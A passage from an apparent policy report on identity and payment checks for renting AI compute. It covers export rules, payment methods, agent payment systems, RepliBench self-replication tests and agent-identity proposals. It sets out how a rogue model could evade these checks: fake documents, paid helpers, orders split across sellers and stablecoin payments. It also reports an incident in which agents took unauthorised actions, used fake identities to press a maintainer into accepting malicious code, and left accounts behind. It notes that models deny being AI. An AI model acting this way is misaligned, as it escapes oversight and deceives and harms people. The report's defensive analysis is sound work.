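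The remote-access restriction does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and sending a chip from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia is neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as data centres "in third countries". A Chinese company could still rent from an American data centre, though the US government could at least order the seller to provide records or stop serving the company.

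### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. The table shows the same calculation for newer hardware, using Nvidia's published speeds.

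| Hardware | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 42 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 2.9 million | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 4.3 million | 3 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 10.1 to 14.4 million | 1 or 2 |

Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds for the Vera Rubin rack, which it presented in January 2026. The number of racks needed to reach the threshold depends on which speed counts, but it is now only a couple either way.

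A data centre could still rent a Chinese company 41 servers, each with eight B200s, without needing a licence. If each server can run 50 instances of a large open-weight model, that is enough for about 2,050 instances. Renting the servers would cost about $2,600 an hour, or $23 million a year, at the median price in November 2026.

The threshold restricts training much more tightly. At full speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training did, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. The leading developers now use many times more computing power than that.

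A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work across several sites, so the rule adds together the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This should work fairly well for training, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Inference servers can work independently, so unconnected data centres could each supply an amount below the threshold. The 200 servers needed for 10,000 instances have a combined TPP of 57.6 million, which is less than five times the threshold, so five data centres would be enough. Deliberately splitting an order to evade export rules is illegal, but investigators would have to notice it and prove intent.

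Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS could lower the threshold or count everything one company rents worldwide, but a worldwide count would require competing sellers to share their customers' names.

### Nvidia's requests, a pending bill and other countries

Under the November rule, a chip supplier needs to know whom its customers serve. Nvidia has reportedly demanded customer lists from neoclouds. These lists could reveal that several neoclouds were serving the same company, which no single neocloud could discover alone. But Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, would also learn a great deal about its customers' business, including which of them were working with its competitors. A list of names would also fail to reveal fronts like Harbour.

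Congress may give the government broader powers over remote access. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, sending it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip in much the same way as a physical export, which could bring data centres in the United States under the same restrictions as those abroad. However, the bill is aimed at foreigners and would not require sellers to identify American customers.

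China comes closest to a general identity requirement. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires real-name registration for many online services, and Chinese cloud companies verify their customers. This makes it harder to buy computing power anonymously, but the government also uses real-name rules to control what people say online. Critics of such rules in other countries fear the same use.

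The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop or use AI systems, but it has no general requirement that companies renting out chips verify their customers. Britain and Singapore don't appear to have one either. Sellers there must still obey sanctions, which forbid them to deal with particular people and companies. Singapore can also punish buyers who lie, but this deters false answers only if sellers ask questions. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

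### The three buyers under each scheme

The table shows what would happen to an anonymous buyer, a barred company and a rogue model that has its own weights. The barred company is Northgate, which uses Harbour to rent 200 B200 servers at one data centre abroad. In this example, Northgate is based in a country under an American arms embargo.

| Scheme | Anonymous buyer | Northgate, through Harbour | Rogue model |
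|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | No check below the threshold, full check above it | Checks on owners and funding after about two months | Could run on one server for decades without a check |
| 2024 proposal (not in force) | Must identify themselves if foreign, fewer questions if American | Harbour's owner passes, unless the seller learns who controls her | Needs somebody's identity, preferably an American's |
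| January 2026 condition | Affected only at licensed data centres in China or Macau | Not affected at this data centre | Affected only at licensed data centres in China or Macau |
| November 2026 rule | Not affected unless acting for a covered company | Licence needed if the supplier or data centre knows about Northgate | Not affected |

The November rule is the strongest of these measures against Northgate because it covers computing power provided for Northgate, whoever signs the contract. Its weakness, shared by ownership checks in general, is that the data centre has to find out about the loan and the customer contract. But the data centre now has a reason to look, because it could lose its supply of chips if it ignores obvious signs.

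The November rule does not cover a rogue model, because it depends on where a customer is headquartered and a rogue model has no headquarters. The 2024 proposal would have been more useful, since the model would have needed a real person's identity to open even a small account. But the model could have used details stolen from an American, and sellers would have had to make only reasonable efforts to check whether the details were genuine.

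Suppose an American forms a company in Ohio, owns all of it, and rents 40 B200 servers in an Ohio data centre. She uses them to run a finished model for a customer she doesn't identify. The servers can run 2,000 instances of the model and cost about $2,560 an hour. The 2024 proposal would have exempted her because she and her company are American. The January condition doesn't apply because the chips aren't in China, and the November rule doesn't apply because nobody has exported them. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, she would reach the original threshold only after almost 11 months.

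She could buy the same amount of inference from a model API with even less legal scrutiny. Egan and Heim's proposal and the 2024 rule both concern sellers of computing infrastructure. The November rule covers "indirect" access to computing power and mentions running models as well as training them, so it might apply to a foreign data centre that sells a model's output to a Chinese company. It would not apply to an American buying for herself, so any identity check would come from the seller's own policy.

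These gaps follow from the purpose of each rule or proposal. The government wrote the 2024 proposal to deal with foreign hackers and the two 2026 rules to deal with China, while Egan and Heim were concerned with the development of the most powerful models. A rule meant to keep large inference capacity from anonymous buyers would have to cover domestic customers and apply whether the chips were training a model or running one.

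### Should the duty be wider?

One argument for a wider duty is that voluntary checks are weak, because a careful seller loses customers to a careless one, including those it was most worried about. A law could bind every seller in a country. The information is also not hard to collect, since most companies have already given it to their bank. Some of the industry has supported the idea. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft called for KYC in advanced AI in 2023.

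A wider duty would need a much lower threshold than the existing proposals, because one server with eight B200s is enough to run a rogue model. Such a server has 288,000 TPP, about a fortieth of the threshold in the November rule. Checking everyone who rents one for an afternoon would be excessive, since many students and small companies do so for only a few hundred dollars. A rule could instead apply once a customer had used the equivalent of one server for a month, which costs about $46,000 at the median price. Very few customers would reach that level unintentionally, and a business spending that much can reasonably provide its registration papers and a selfie of a director.

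Critics can point to the cost of know-your-customer checks in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and the evidence that this spending keeps determined criminals out of banks is weak. Cloud companies would have far fewer customers to check if the duty applied only to heavy users of AI chips. Still, the costs would fall hardest on small sellers and marketplaces, and this might push even more of the market towards the largest companies.

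The duty could also encourage buyers to rent from sellers in countries without such a law, or to buy their own servers. International agreement would help with foreign sellers, and Egan and Heim suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to coordinate national rules. But the FATF has been promoting its banking standards since 1989, and most countries still don't apply its rules on company ownership effectively. Demand for American chips could make countries adopt rules on computing power faster, since the US government can block chip sales to those that won't cooperate.

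Some people would also object to letting a government cut off a customer's computing power, because an AI company that loses access to its chips may go out of business before a court hears its case. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 came without warning or published reasons, and a government could disconnect customers in the same way. Any such law should require the government to give its reasons and allow a quick appeal, and should reserve temporary suspension for emergencies.

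The most serious objection is that a wider duty would not have stopped the woman in Ohio. She is a real person with a real company and would pass any test a seller could reasonably apply. Under the wider duty, though, the seller would have her name on file and would have asked her who the computing power was for. If she lied, prosecutors could charge her, and if someone traced a rogue model to those servers, the police would know who had rented them. That is probably enough to justify a company check for customers who spend tens of thousands of dollars a month, but not for everyone who rents a server.

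## Payment checks: what a card, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency tells the seller

Since no law makes most sellers of GPU time verify their customers, many use payment as a substitute. DigitalOcean, a mid-sized cloud company, says in *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* that it uses payment information to verify identity and keep out spammers and bots. Its competitor Vultr gives the same reason. Akamai requires a payment method even for a free trial.

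A card payment gives the seller some evidence of identity because the cardholder has usually shown a bank identification. The seller benefits from that check without handling a passport. But the bank only approves or declines the payment and doesn't share what it found, so the seller learns at most that a bank once checked someone's identity. Vultr also counts cryptocurrency as a valid payment method, and those payments may not involve a bank.

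### What each payment method reveals

A customer paying by credit card gives a name, a billing address and a card number, which shows the issuing bank and country. The seller can compare some of these details with the bank's records, and AWS lists a mismatched name or address as one reason for a declined card. When someone opens an AWS account, the bank can also ask the customer directly for a texted code, approval in its app or a biometric check, according to AWS's *Managing your payment verifications*. Genesis Cloud, a GPU seller, accepts only cards that support this kind of check and places a temporary $1 hold on each, according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*.

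A stolen card number is much less useful if the bank confirms payments by sending a code to the cardholder's phone, because the thief needs the phone too. But the code doesn't show who will use the chips. An employee of a barred company or somebody helping a rogue model can pay with their own card.

The issuer of a prepaid card may know very little about whoever holds it. DigitalOcean refuses prepaid and virtual cards. AWS accepts prepaid cards from certain issuers but advises against them because a payment might fail when the balance runs out, rather than because of concerns about identity.

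Large customers often pay by invoice. If they use the chips first and pay later, the seller is lending them money, so it has good reason to run a credit check. A credit check could expose Harbour, the imaginary front company, because its accounts would probably show a large loan and only one customer. But Harbour could avoid the check by paying in advance. The bank transfer would then show Harbour's name, and only Harbour's own bank would see the money arriving from Northgate.

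Many smaller sellers require all customers to pay in advance. The customer buys credit, and the machines stop when it runs out, so the seller doesn't need to know whether the customer could pay a bill later. With prepaid credit, the payer and the user can also be different people. According to Vast.ai's *Billing* page, customers can transfer credit to another user by entering that person's email address. Vast.ai keeps a record of the transfer, but the recipient may never have entered card details.

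A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. USDC is the most common one in payments by software. Anybody can create a wallet to hold it without giving a name. A seller that directly accepts USDC learns the wallet's address and can look up its past payments on the blockchain, the public ledger that records them. The ledger contains no names, but investigators can sometimes trace the money back to an exchange that knows who its customer is.

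A payment processor often handles the buyer's payment to the seller. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for Vultr and Vast.ai, says the law requires it to collect information about shoppers for any transaction. In 2019 it began asking for photo identification from anyone paying $3,000 or more. At the median price, that amount rents a server with eight B200s for about 47 hours, so anyone who paid for a few days in a single payment would reach the threshold. BitPay's current help page lists no amount.

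Processors also make mistakes. Dechert's *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry* describes how BitPay let through about 2,100 payments from people in sanctioned places, including Iran and North Korea, between 2013 and 2018. The payments totaled only about $129,000, or roughly $61 each. The case is old, but it suggests how easily small payments go unnoticed.

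### The terms of four sellers

The table compares a large cloud, a smaller GPU cloud, a marketplace and a decentralised network, where independent operators bid to host each customer's job.

| Seller | Cards and bank payments | Cryptocurrency | Identity check linked to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Most cards, including some prepaid; bank debit for some customers | Not on its list of accepted methods | Identity or business licence for customers in China who use a local UnionPay card |
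| Runpod | Cards; invoices above $5,000 | Yes, through processors | Whatever the cryptocurrency processor requires |
| Vast.ai | Cards | Yes, through BitPay and Crypto.com | None of its own, but BitPay collects shoppers' details |
| Akash Network | Cards | Yes, from the customer's own wallet | None mentioned; its main website needs only an email address to sign up |

None of the four sellers states an amount above which it will itself demand identification. AWS's rule depends on the customer's country and card, according to *You can now use your China UnionPay credit card* (2025). Runpod tells customers in its *Billing overview* to complete any know-your-customer (KYC) checks the payment processor requires before their first cryptocurrency payment, so the processor, rather than Runpod, may decide whether a buyer has to show a passport.

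Akash Network offers the most anonymous way to rent chips. Its main website gives new users $1 of credit without asking for a card, but they can't rent high-end chips such as the H100 and B200 until they add a payment method. The website no longer accepts payment from customers' own cryptocurrency wallets. Akash Network's *Try Akash Console* directs customers who want to pay that way to a separate app, which they host themselves. An anonymous buyer who already has cryptocurrency could therefore rent chips without dealing with a bank or a payment processor. The number of high-end chips they could rent would depend on how many the operators had free.

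Some designs for shared computing do not check identity. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which people's home GPUs run inference for strangers. Because participants can create new digital identities for free, the design relies on reputation and on withholding the earnings of operators who cheat. These measures protect customers from dishonest operators, but nobody learns who the customers are.

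### Chargebacks and payment history

Sellers have their own reason to check cards. If a cardholder tells the bank that they never approved a payment, the bank can reverse it (a chargeback), but the seller cannot take back the GPU time. If a seller with a 20% profit margin spends $4,000 to supply $5,000 worth of GPU time and then loses the whole payment, it needs $20,000 of honest sales to make up the loss.

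Chargebacks give sellers a financial reason to check that the cardholder agreed to pay, but not to check who the customer is. A helper who willingly pays for a rogue model's server will never dispute the charge. Cryptocurrency payments can't normally be reversed, so a seller that accepts them has less financial reason to check the customers who use them, even though it knows the least about those customers. The seller must still comply with sanctions, and its payment processor may do some of the checking.

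Sellers also learn from how a customer has paid in the past. Runpod limits new accounts to $80 an hour by default and raises the limit as an account builds up a history. At the median price, $80 an hour is just enough for one server with eight B200s. Vast.ai lets established customers run a small negative balance before it deletes their data, and allows a larger one for those who have spent more.

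A good payment history is useful evidence that a customer will pay the next bill, but poor evidence of anything else, since a rogue model with a steady income could pay promptly for months. Requiring such a history does impose a delay, though, and a fraudster using stolen cards will probably struggle to keep one account in good standing for long.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Until recently, software could normally buy things only through a payment method that a person had set up for it. Since 2025 several companies have introduced systems that let AI agents pay more directly. Visa distinguishes between agents that shop for a person, for example by booking a flight, and programs that pay each other tiny amounts for data or computing power. Cards suit shopping agents but are too expensive for tiny payments between programs, because the fixed fee can exceed the price.

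The card-based systems, such as Visa's Intelligent Commerce, try to connect each purchase to somebody the bank already knows. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to OpenZeppelin (2026). The user does not have to approve each payment and may only have given the agent a budget and instructions.

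An AI agent can now open a cloud account through a system that Cloudflare built with the payment company Stripe. Stripe vouches for the user's identity and supplies a payment token, which lets the seller charge the user without the agent receiving the card number. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one automatically. InfoQ (2026) reports a default spending cap of $100 a month for each seller, enough for about an hour and a half on a B200 server. Stripe says users can set their own caps.

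The main system for stablecoin payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. An AI agent requests something from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request. Another company, called a facilitator, then checks the payment and records it on the blockchain. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, an API key or human approval.

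A buyer can make an x402 payment without anyone having verified their identity. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, points out that x402 was not built to establish who is responsible for a payment. Agents' owners can register their wallets publicly, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. A wallet may still belong to a known customer. Solana Compass reports that in August 2026 the finance company Ramp made x402 wallets available to more than 70,000 business customers, who can let agents spend from company budgets. But the seller sees the same kind of payment whether the wallet belongs to one of these businesses or to somebody who has never shown identification.

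Buying model access seems to be one of the main uses of x402. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments by September 2026 on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase. Model inference was the largest category.

Counts of x402 payments greatly exaggerate how much agents buy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. The study traced where each wallet's money came from and grouped wallets that appeared linked. About 85% of the payments stayed within one wallet or one linked group. Some operators may have inflated their volumes deliberately, since facilitators pay the transaction fees and some schemes reward high volumes. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached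 an identifiable service, although up to $20.3 million might have been genuine.

Hodge used a different method and also found little activity by AI agents. The analysis began with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, 0.6% to 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) looked like the work of agents. The test may miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price, because they look like ordinary scripts.

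Hodge estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. One B200 server costs about $46,000 a month, so their combined spending would not cover a quarter of that. x402 is a working example of buying without identification, but so far a very small one. The estimate leaves out agents that pay by card or through ordinary API accounts, which may well be most agents.

### Is payment the tightest point of control or the loosest?

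Payment is arguably the tightest point of control, because large amounts of computing power require large sums of money, which are hard to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial investigations are very well suited to finding secret training projects. It estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million. Splitting the purchases might not hide them, because banks and investigators already look for criminals who split their money into small sums.

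Billing records could also help verify how much a customer uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total use and report it twice a year to BIS or accredited auditors. Audits would check these totals against bills, usage data and records of which machines a customer had. The paper adds that the companies would probably have to share information to catch customers who use several providers at once.

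Payment companies may already be able to see some buyer activity that sellers can't. Runpod, Vast.ai and Akash all process cards through Stripe. If a buyer used one card at all three, no single seller would know, but Stripe could in principle notice. Payment companies are therefore in a promising position to detect buyers who spread orders across many sellers, although they currently look mainly for fraud.

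Payment is a weak control because one person can easily pay for another. A card can belong to a helper, a front company or a theft victim, and the seller may receive the same approval from the bank in each case. Some sellers accept cryptocurrency, and at least one way to pay on Akash involves no bank. Payments through x402 are usually a few cents, far below the amounts that trigger most financial checks.

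How much a payment reveals depends on the size of the purchase. Running 10,000 instances of a large open-weight model costs about $9.3 million a month at the median price. Somebody has to earn, hold and move that money, which gives banks, exchanges and the police many chances to notice, even if the purchase is split among 200 sellers who each see only an ordinary bill for $46,000. But one server costs about $1,500 a day, which a willing helper with a good credit card could pay without looking unusual.

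Paying in stablecoins would remove some of these chances. A rogue model that earned USDC and spent it directly on GPUs might never need a bank, though one that earned dollars would need somebody to exchange them for stablecoins. Circle, which issues USDC, can still freeze the coins in a particular wallet. But it would first have to learn which wallet belonged to the rogue model, and x402 payments don't include that information.

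## Whether software can become a customer on its own

Software can now pay for computing power with a card token or a stablecoin, so identity checks may be the main obstacle to software becoming a customer on its own. An automated buyer is software that opens accounts or makes purchases without a person approving each step. Most automated buyers work for somebody, so a seller that wants to keep out a rogue model has to do so without turning away these buyers as well.

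### Four explanations for one order

Suppose a program orders another eight-GPU server from a GPU seller at three in the morning. The account is in good standing, and the payment goes through. The table shows four possible explanations for the order.

| Who placed the order | Whose identity is on the account | Did the account holder authorise it? | What the seller learns by phoning the account holder |
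|---|---|---|---|
| A script run by a verified company | The company's | Yes, by writing the script | The company confirms the order |
| A personal agent spending its owner's money | The owner's | Yes, by setting a task or budget | The owner confirms the order |
| An agent exceeding its owner's instructions | The owner's | No | The owner is surprised and can stop it |
| A rogue model with no owner | A helper's, or a stolen one | Only if the holder is a helper | A helper lies, a theft victim is surprised |

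The seller can't tell from the order alone whether it came from an agent that had exceeded its instructions or from a rogue model with a helper. A phone call would usually expose the agent, but not the rogue model if its helper was willing to lie.

A developer can also deliberately leave an agent without an owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing power and keep running after their developer leaves. The developer could open and verify the accounts before leaving. The seller would then have a real person's identity on file, but that person would no longer control the agent.

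These agents don't seem to earn enough yet to pay for their own computing. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Running one instance of a large open-weight model costs about $215 a week at the median B200 price. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which agents succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects. Both results date from 2025, and current models can probably earn more.

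### What a ban on automated purchases would do

A seller that banned all automated purchases would disrupt the many businesses that rely on them. Suppose a company needs eight GPU servers for the six busiest hours of the day and two for the rest. If a script starts and stops the extra servers, the company uses 84 server-hours a day, which cost about $5,400. Renting all eight around the clock would cost about $12,300. Without the script, employees would have to watch demand day and night to place the orders by hand. A ban would also block people who want an agent to shop for them, which Visa, Stripe and others have built payment systems to allow.

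To enforce a ban, the seller would have to recognise when a customer is software. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to detect bots, were already inadequate against sophisticated AI in 2024, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

Asking the customer whether it is an AI is unreliable too. *RealityTest*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in June 2026, collected questions that people would ask to find out whether they were talking to an AI. When the questions were direct, the 17 text models tested admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. A one-sentence instruction never to admit it cut the rates to between 3% and 27%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human without any such instruction if the task rewarded it.

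A ban would therefore mostly catch agents whose owners disclosed them, and it would give those owners a reason to hide them. It makes more sense for a seller to check who is responsible for the account than whether a person placed the order. The seller could verify somebody's identity when the account opens and then let software buy up to an agreed amount. A rogue model would still have to pass the identity check or find somebody to pass it.

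### What RepliBench tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests whether AI models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The institute identified four: getting the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. It wrote 20 families of tasks to cover them, with either 65 or 86 individual tasks (its announcement gives both figures). For safety, the models worked in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

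Two of the task families are directly relevant to sellers' checks. In one, the model had to sign up for an AWS account and complete simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it had to fool a simple know-your-customer check with a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie.

The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested only on the hardest versions. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each would pass about half the time. This scoring makes sense for a rogue model that can keep trying, but it overstates the chances of one dealing with a seller who allows only one or two attempts.

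The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, renting machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments, but every model failed the identity check. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since it ran the tests.

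### Results since then

Scores have risen quickly overall. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The report groups its results into broad categories, so readers can't tell whether any model had passed the identity check.

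There appears to be no public score on that check for any model released in 2026. By late October, the UK AI Security Institute had listed no newer RepliBench results on its blog. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those tests provide little evidence about whether a model can pass identity checks that require passports and selfies.

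One of these incidents does show what a model may do when an identity would be useful. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with internet access on and some of the models' safeguards off (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

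In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts behind, which later agents found and used. The institute is still unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

The agent exceeded its owner's instructions. Checking the owner would not have helped, because a government institute would pass any identity check. The institute's own security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. A GPU seller that saw similar behaviour could at least have reached a responsible person quickly.

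The incident does not show that a model could pass a full identity check. Creating an online profile is much easier than presenting a physical passport and a live face. RepliBench's check was also simpler than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a model could pass it and still fail theirs.

But the failures in 2025 are weak evidence about current models, for two reasons besides their age. Models sometimes skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after identifying the test as a simulation, and a rogue model might do neither. The test also required the model to produce the images itself, without help.

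Testing abilities separately can also make models look more dangerous than they are. If a model needed five steps to set up a copy of itself and had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all five on the first try only 8% of the time. It could retry the steps that failed, but each failure would give a seller another chance to notice.

### People who pass the check for the model

The easiest way for a rogue model to get past an identity check is to have a person take it. Some people might do this willingly. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release independent agents as experiments or out of ideology, and such a developer might well let an agent use their passport.

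Some people would help software pass an identity check for money. The website RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and the reported Russian trade in verified Claude accounts suggests that some people will lend their documents for a fee. Others might not know they were helping software. The models in RepliBench had some success persuading simulated people to send them money, and a person who thinks they are signing up on behalf of an ordinary employer has little reason to be suspicious.

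Paying a helper would add little to a rogue model's costs. A one-off payment of $1,000 would raise the first month's bill for a server with eight B200s by about 2%. Keeping helpers quiet would be harder. If each helper had a 2% chance per month of going to the police or telling a friend who then did, a single helper would probably keep quiet for years. With 200 helpers, there would be a 98% chance that at least one talked in the first month.

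The model might lose only one account to a leak, so its continued access depends on how fast it can replace lost accounts. Qu and colleagues describe a population of agents as surviving if it creates new copies faster than others shut them down. If sellers closed five of a rogue model's accounts a week and it could recruit only three new helpers a week, it would eventually run out of accounts, even if every helper passed the identity check.

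Even if a rogue model cannot pass the checks itself, one person who can pass them could get it an account. The argument that checks would stop a model that needs only one account therefore has to assume that nobody who passes them will help, which is harder to defend. Checks are a more serious obstacle to a model that needs hundreds of accounts, but only if sellers limit how much each verified person can buy. Otherwise one helper with a company could rent all the servers the model needs.

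### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

Several researchers have proposed that AI agents carry identification. *Visibility into AI Agents*, an early statement of the idea, suggests identifiers that link an agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company running it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe how this could work. The company running an agent would issue an ID containing a unique string and information such as the agent's past incidents. The agent would send the ID with each request, and a digital signature would let a seller check who had issued it. If the agent misbehaved, the seller could report the ID to the issuer, which could shut the agent down.

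An ID could also list the agents that its holder has created. A GPU seller could then see that 50 apparently unrelated customers came from one original agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The seller doesn't need to see the name if a trusted intermediary holds it.

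Identity checks on AI agents only work across the market if every seller recognises the same identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If identifiers were only local, an agent banned by one seller could sign up with another as a new customer.

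Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 proposal that an owner can lend an ID, or an agent with an ID can buy something and hand it over, which they compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. Computing power is especially easy to hand over because the buyer only has to share a password. The proposal also leaves open how to issue IDs to agents that people run on their own or rented hardware, with no company in between. A rogue model that holds its own weights would be in that position.

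A rogue model could avoid identification by leaving out the ID and posing as a person or an ordinary script. IDs would restrain it only if sellers restricted every customer without one, including people. Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep serving agents without IDs, perhaps at a lower rate. This is reasonable for web searches, but a GPU seller that followed the advice might still rent a rogue model the single server it needs to keep running.

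### Know-your-agent schemes

Identity-verification companies have begun to sell a version of this idea as "know your agent", or KYA. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) compares it to KYC, with checks on the agent's permissions as well as its identity. In March 2026 one of these companies, Vouched, donated its specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, which has renamed it KYA-OS. The foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* explains that a service needs to know which agent it is dealing with, who sent it, and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do.

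*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms also ask which model the agent runs on, how much it may spend and how somebody can revoke its authority. The firm would have to keep checking, because an agent can switch to a different model after the firm approves it. A legal person, meaning a human or a company, would always be accountable.

These schemes would be most useful against an agent that exceeds its instructions. If an owner signs a permission to spend $500 on computing power and the seller checks it, the agent's order for $5,000 fails. But the owner has to set a clear limit. In the July incident, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people.

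Know Your Agent (KYA) checks don't bind an agent that avoids them, and some designs for agent identity don't require a responsible person. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one in which agents issue their own identities without a human sponsor and earn trust through a public record of their transactions. A seller could use this record to recognise a returning customer, but would have nobody to hold responsible. A rogue model with a bad reputation could also issue itself a new identity and start again.

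### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues instead propose a "personhood credential", which proves only that its holder is a unique human being. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one, after a check that includes an offline step, such as appearing in person. Cryptography would let the holder show each seller only a pseudonym, and nobody could link a person's pseudonyms across sellers, even if the sellers and the issuer worked together.

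The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues believed was the case in 2024. They were much less confident in selfies, and urged standards bodies to reconsider how far to trust them. Anyone a seller banned could not return under a new name, because each person would have only one credential.

Of the three remedies, only requiring a credential from every new customer would seriously constrain an agent that avoids identification. A rogue model couldn't become a customer by withholding its identity or issuing itself one. It would have to find a person with a credential who was willing to use it on the model's behalf.

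The credential, like a passport check, would not show who used the account afterwards. Accepting credentials from several issuers would keep people from having to depend on one, but someone with credentials from four issuers might be able to open four accounts. The credential also would not show who owns or controls a business, so companies would need a separate check. Personal agents could still work if their owners vouched for them with their own credentials.

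Separate pseudonyms would also make it easier to spread purchases across sellers. Suppose each of the 71 GPU sellers on Dogan's list allowed a new customer one eight-GPU server. A helper with a single credential could open an account at all 71, and the sellers could not discover that they were serving the same person. Three helpers could rent the 200 servers needed to run 10,000 instances. If the sellers held passport details instead, a law could at least require them to compare names.

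## Usage limits, and recognising many accounts as one buyer

A rogue model can get an account through one helper who passes an identity check, but a usage limit still caps how much that account can use. A buyer can get more by opening more accounts, so limits hold back a large buyer only if the seller can tell that the accounts belong to the same buyer.

### How sellers enforce limits

Sellers of model access mostly use rate limits, which cap use per minute, and spending caps, which limit the monthly bill. Sellers of GPU time use quotas, which cap how many chips a customer can run at once.

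Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company enforces its per-minute limits with the token bucket algorithm. The seller keeps a counter for each customer that refills steadily until it is full. Each request lowers the counter, and the seller refuses any request that needs more than is left. (These "tokens" are units of permission, not the words or parts of words in which sellers measure text.) If the counter holds at most *B* units and gains *r* units a second, a customer can use at most *B* + *rt* units in *t* seconds.

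For a limit of 60 requests a minute, *r* is one per second. If *B* is 60, a customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and 120 in the first minute. If *B* is 1, the customer has to spread requests out evenly. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

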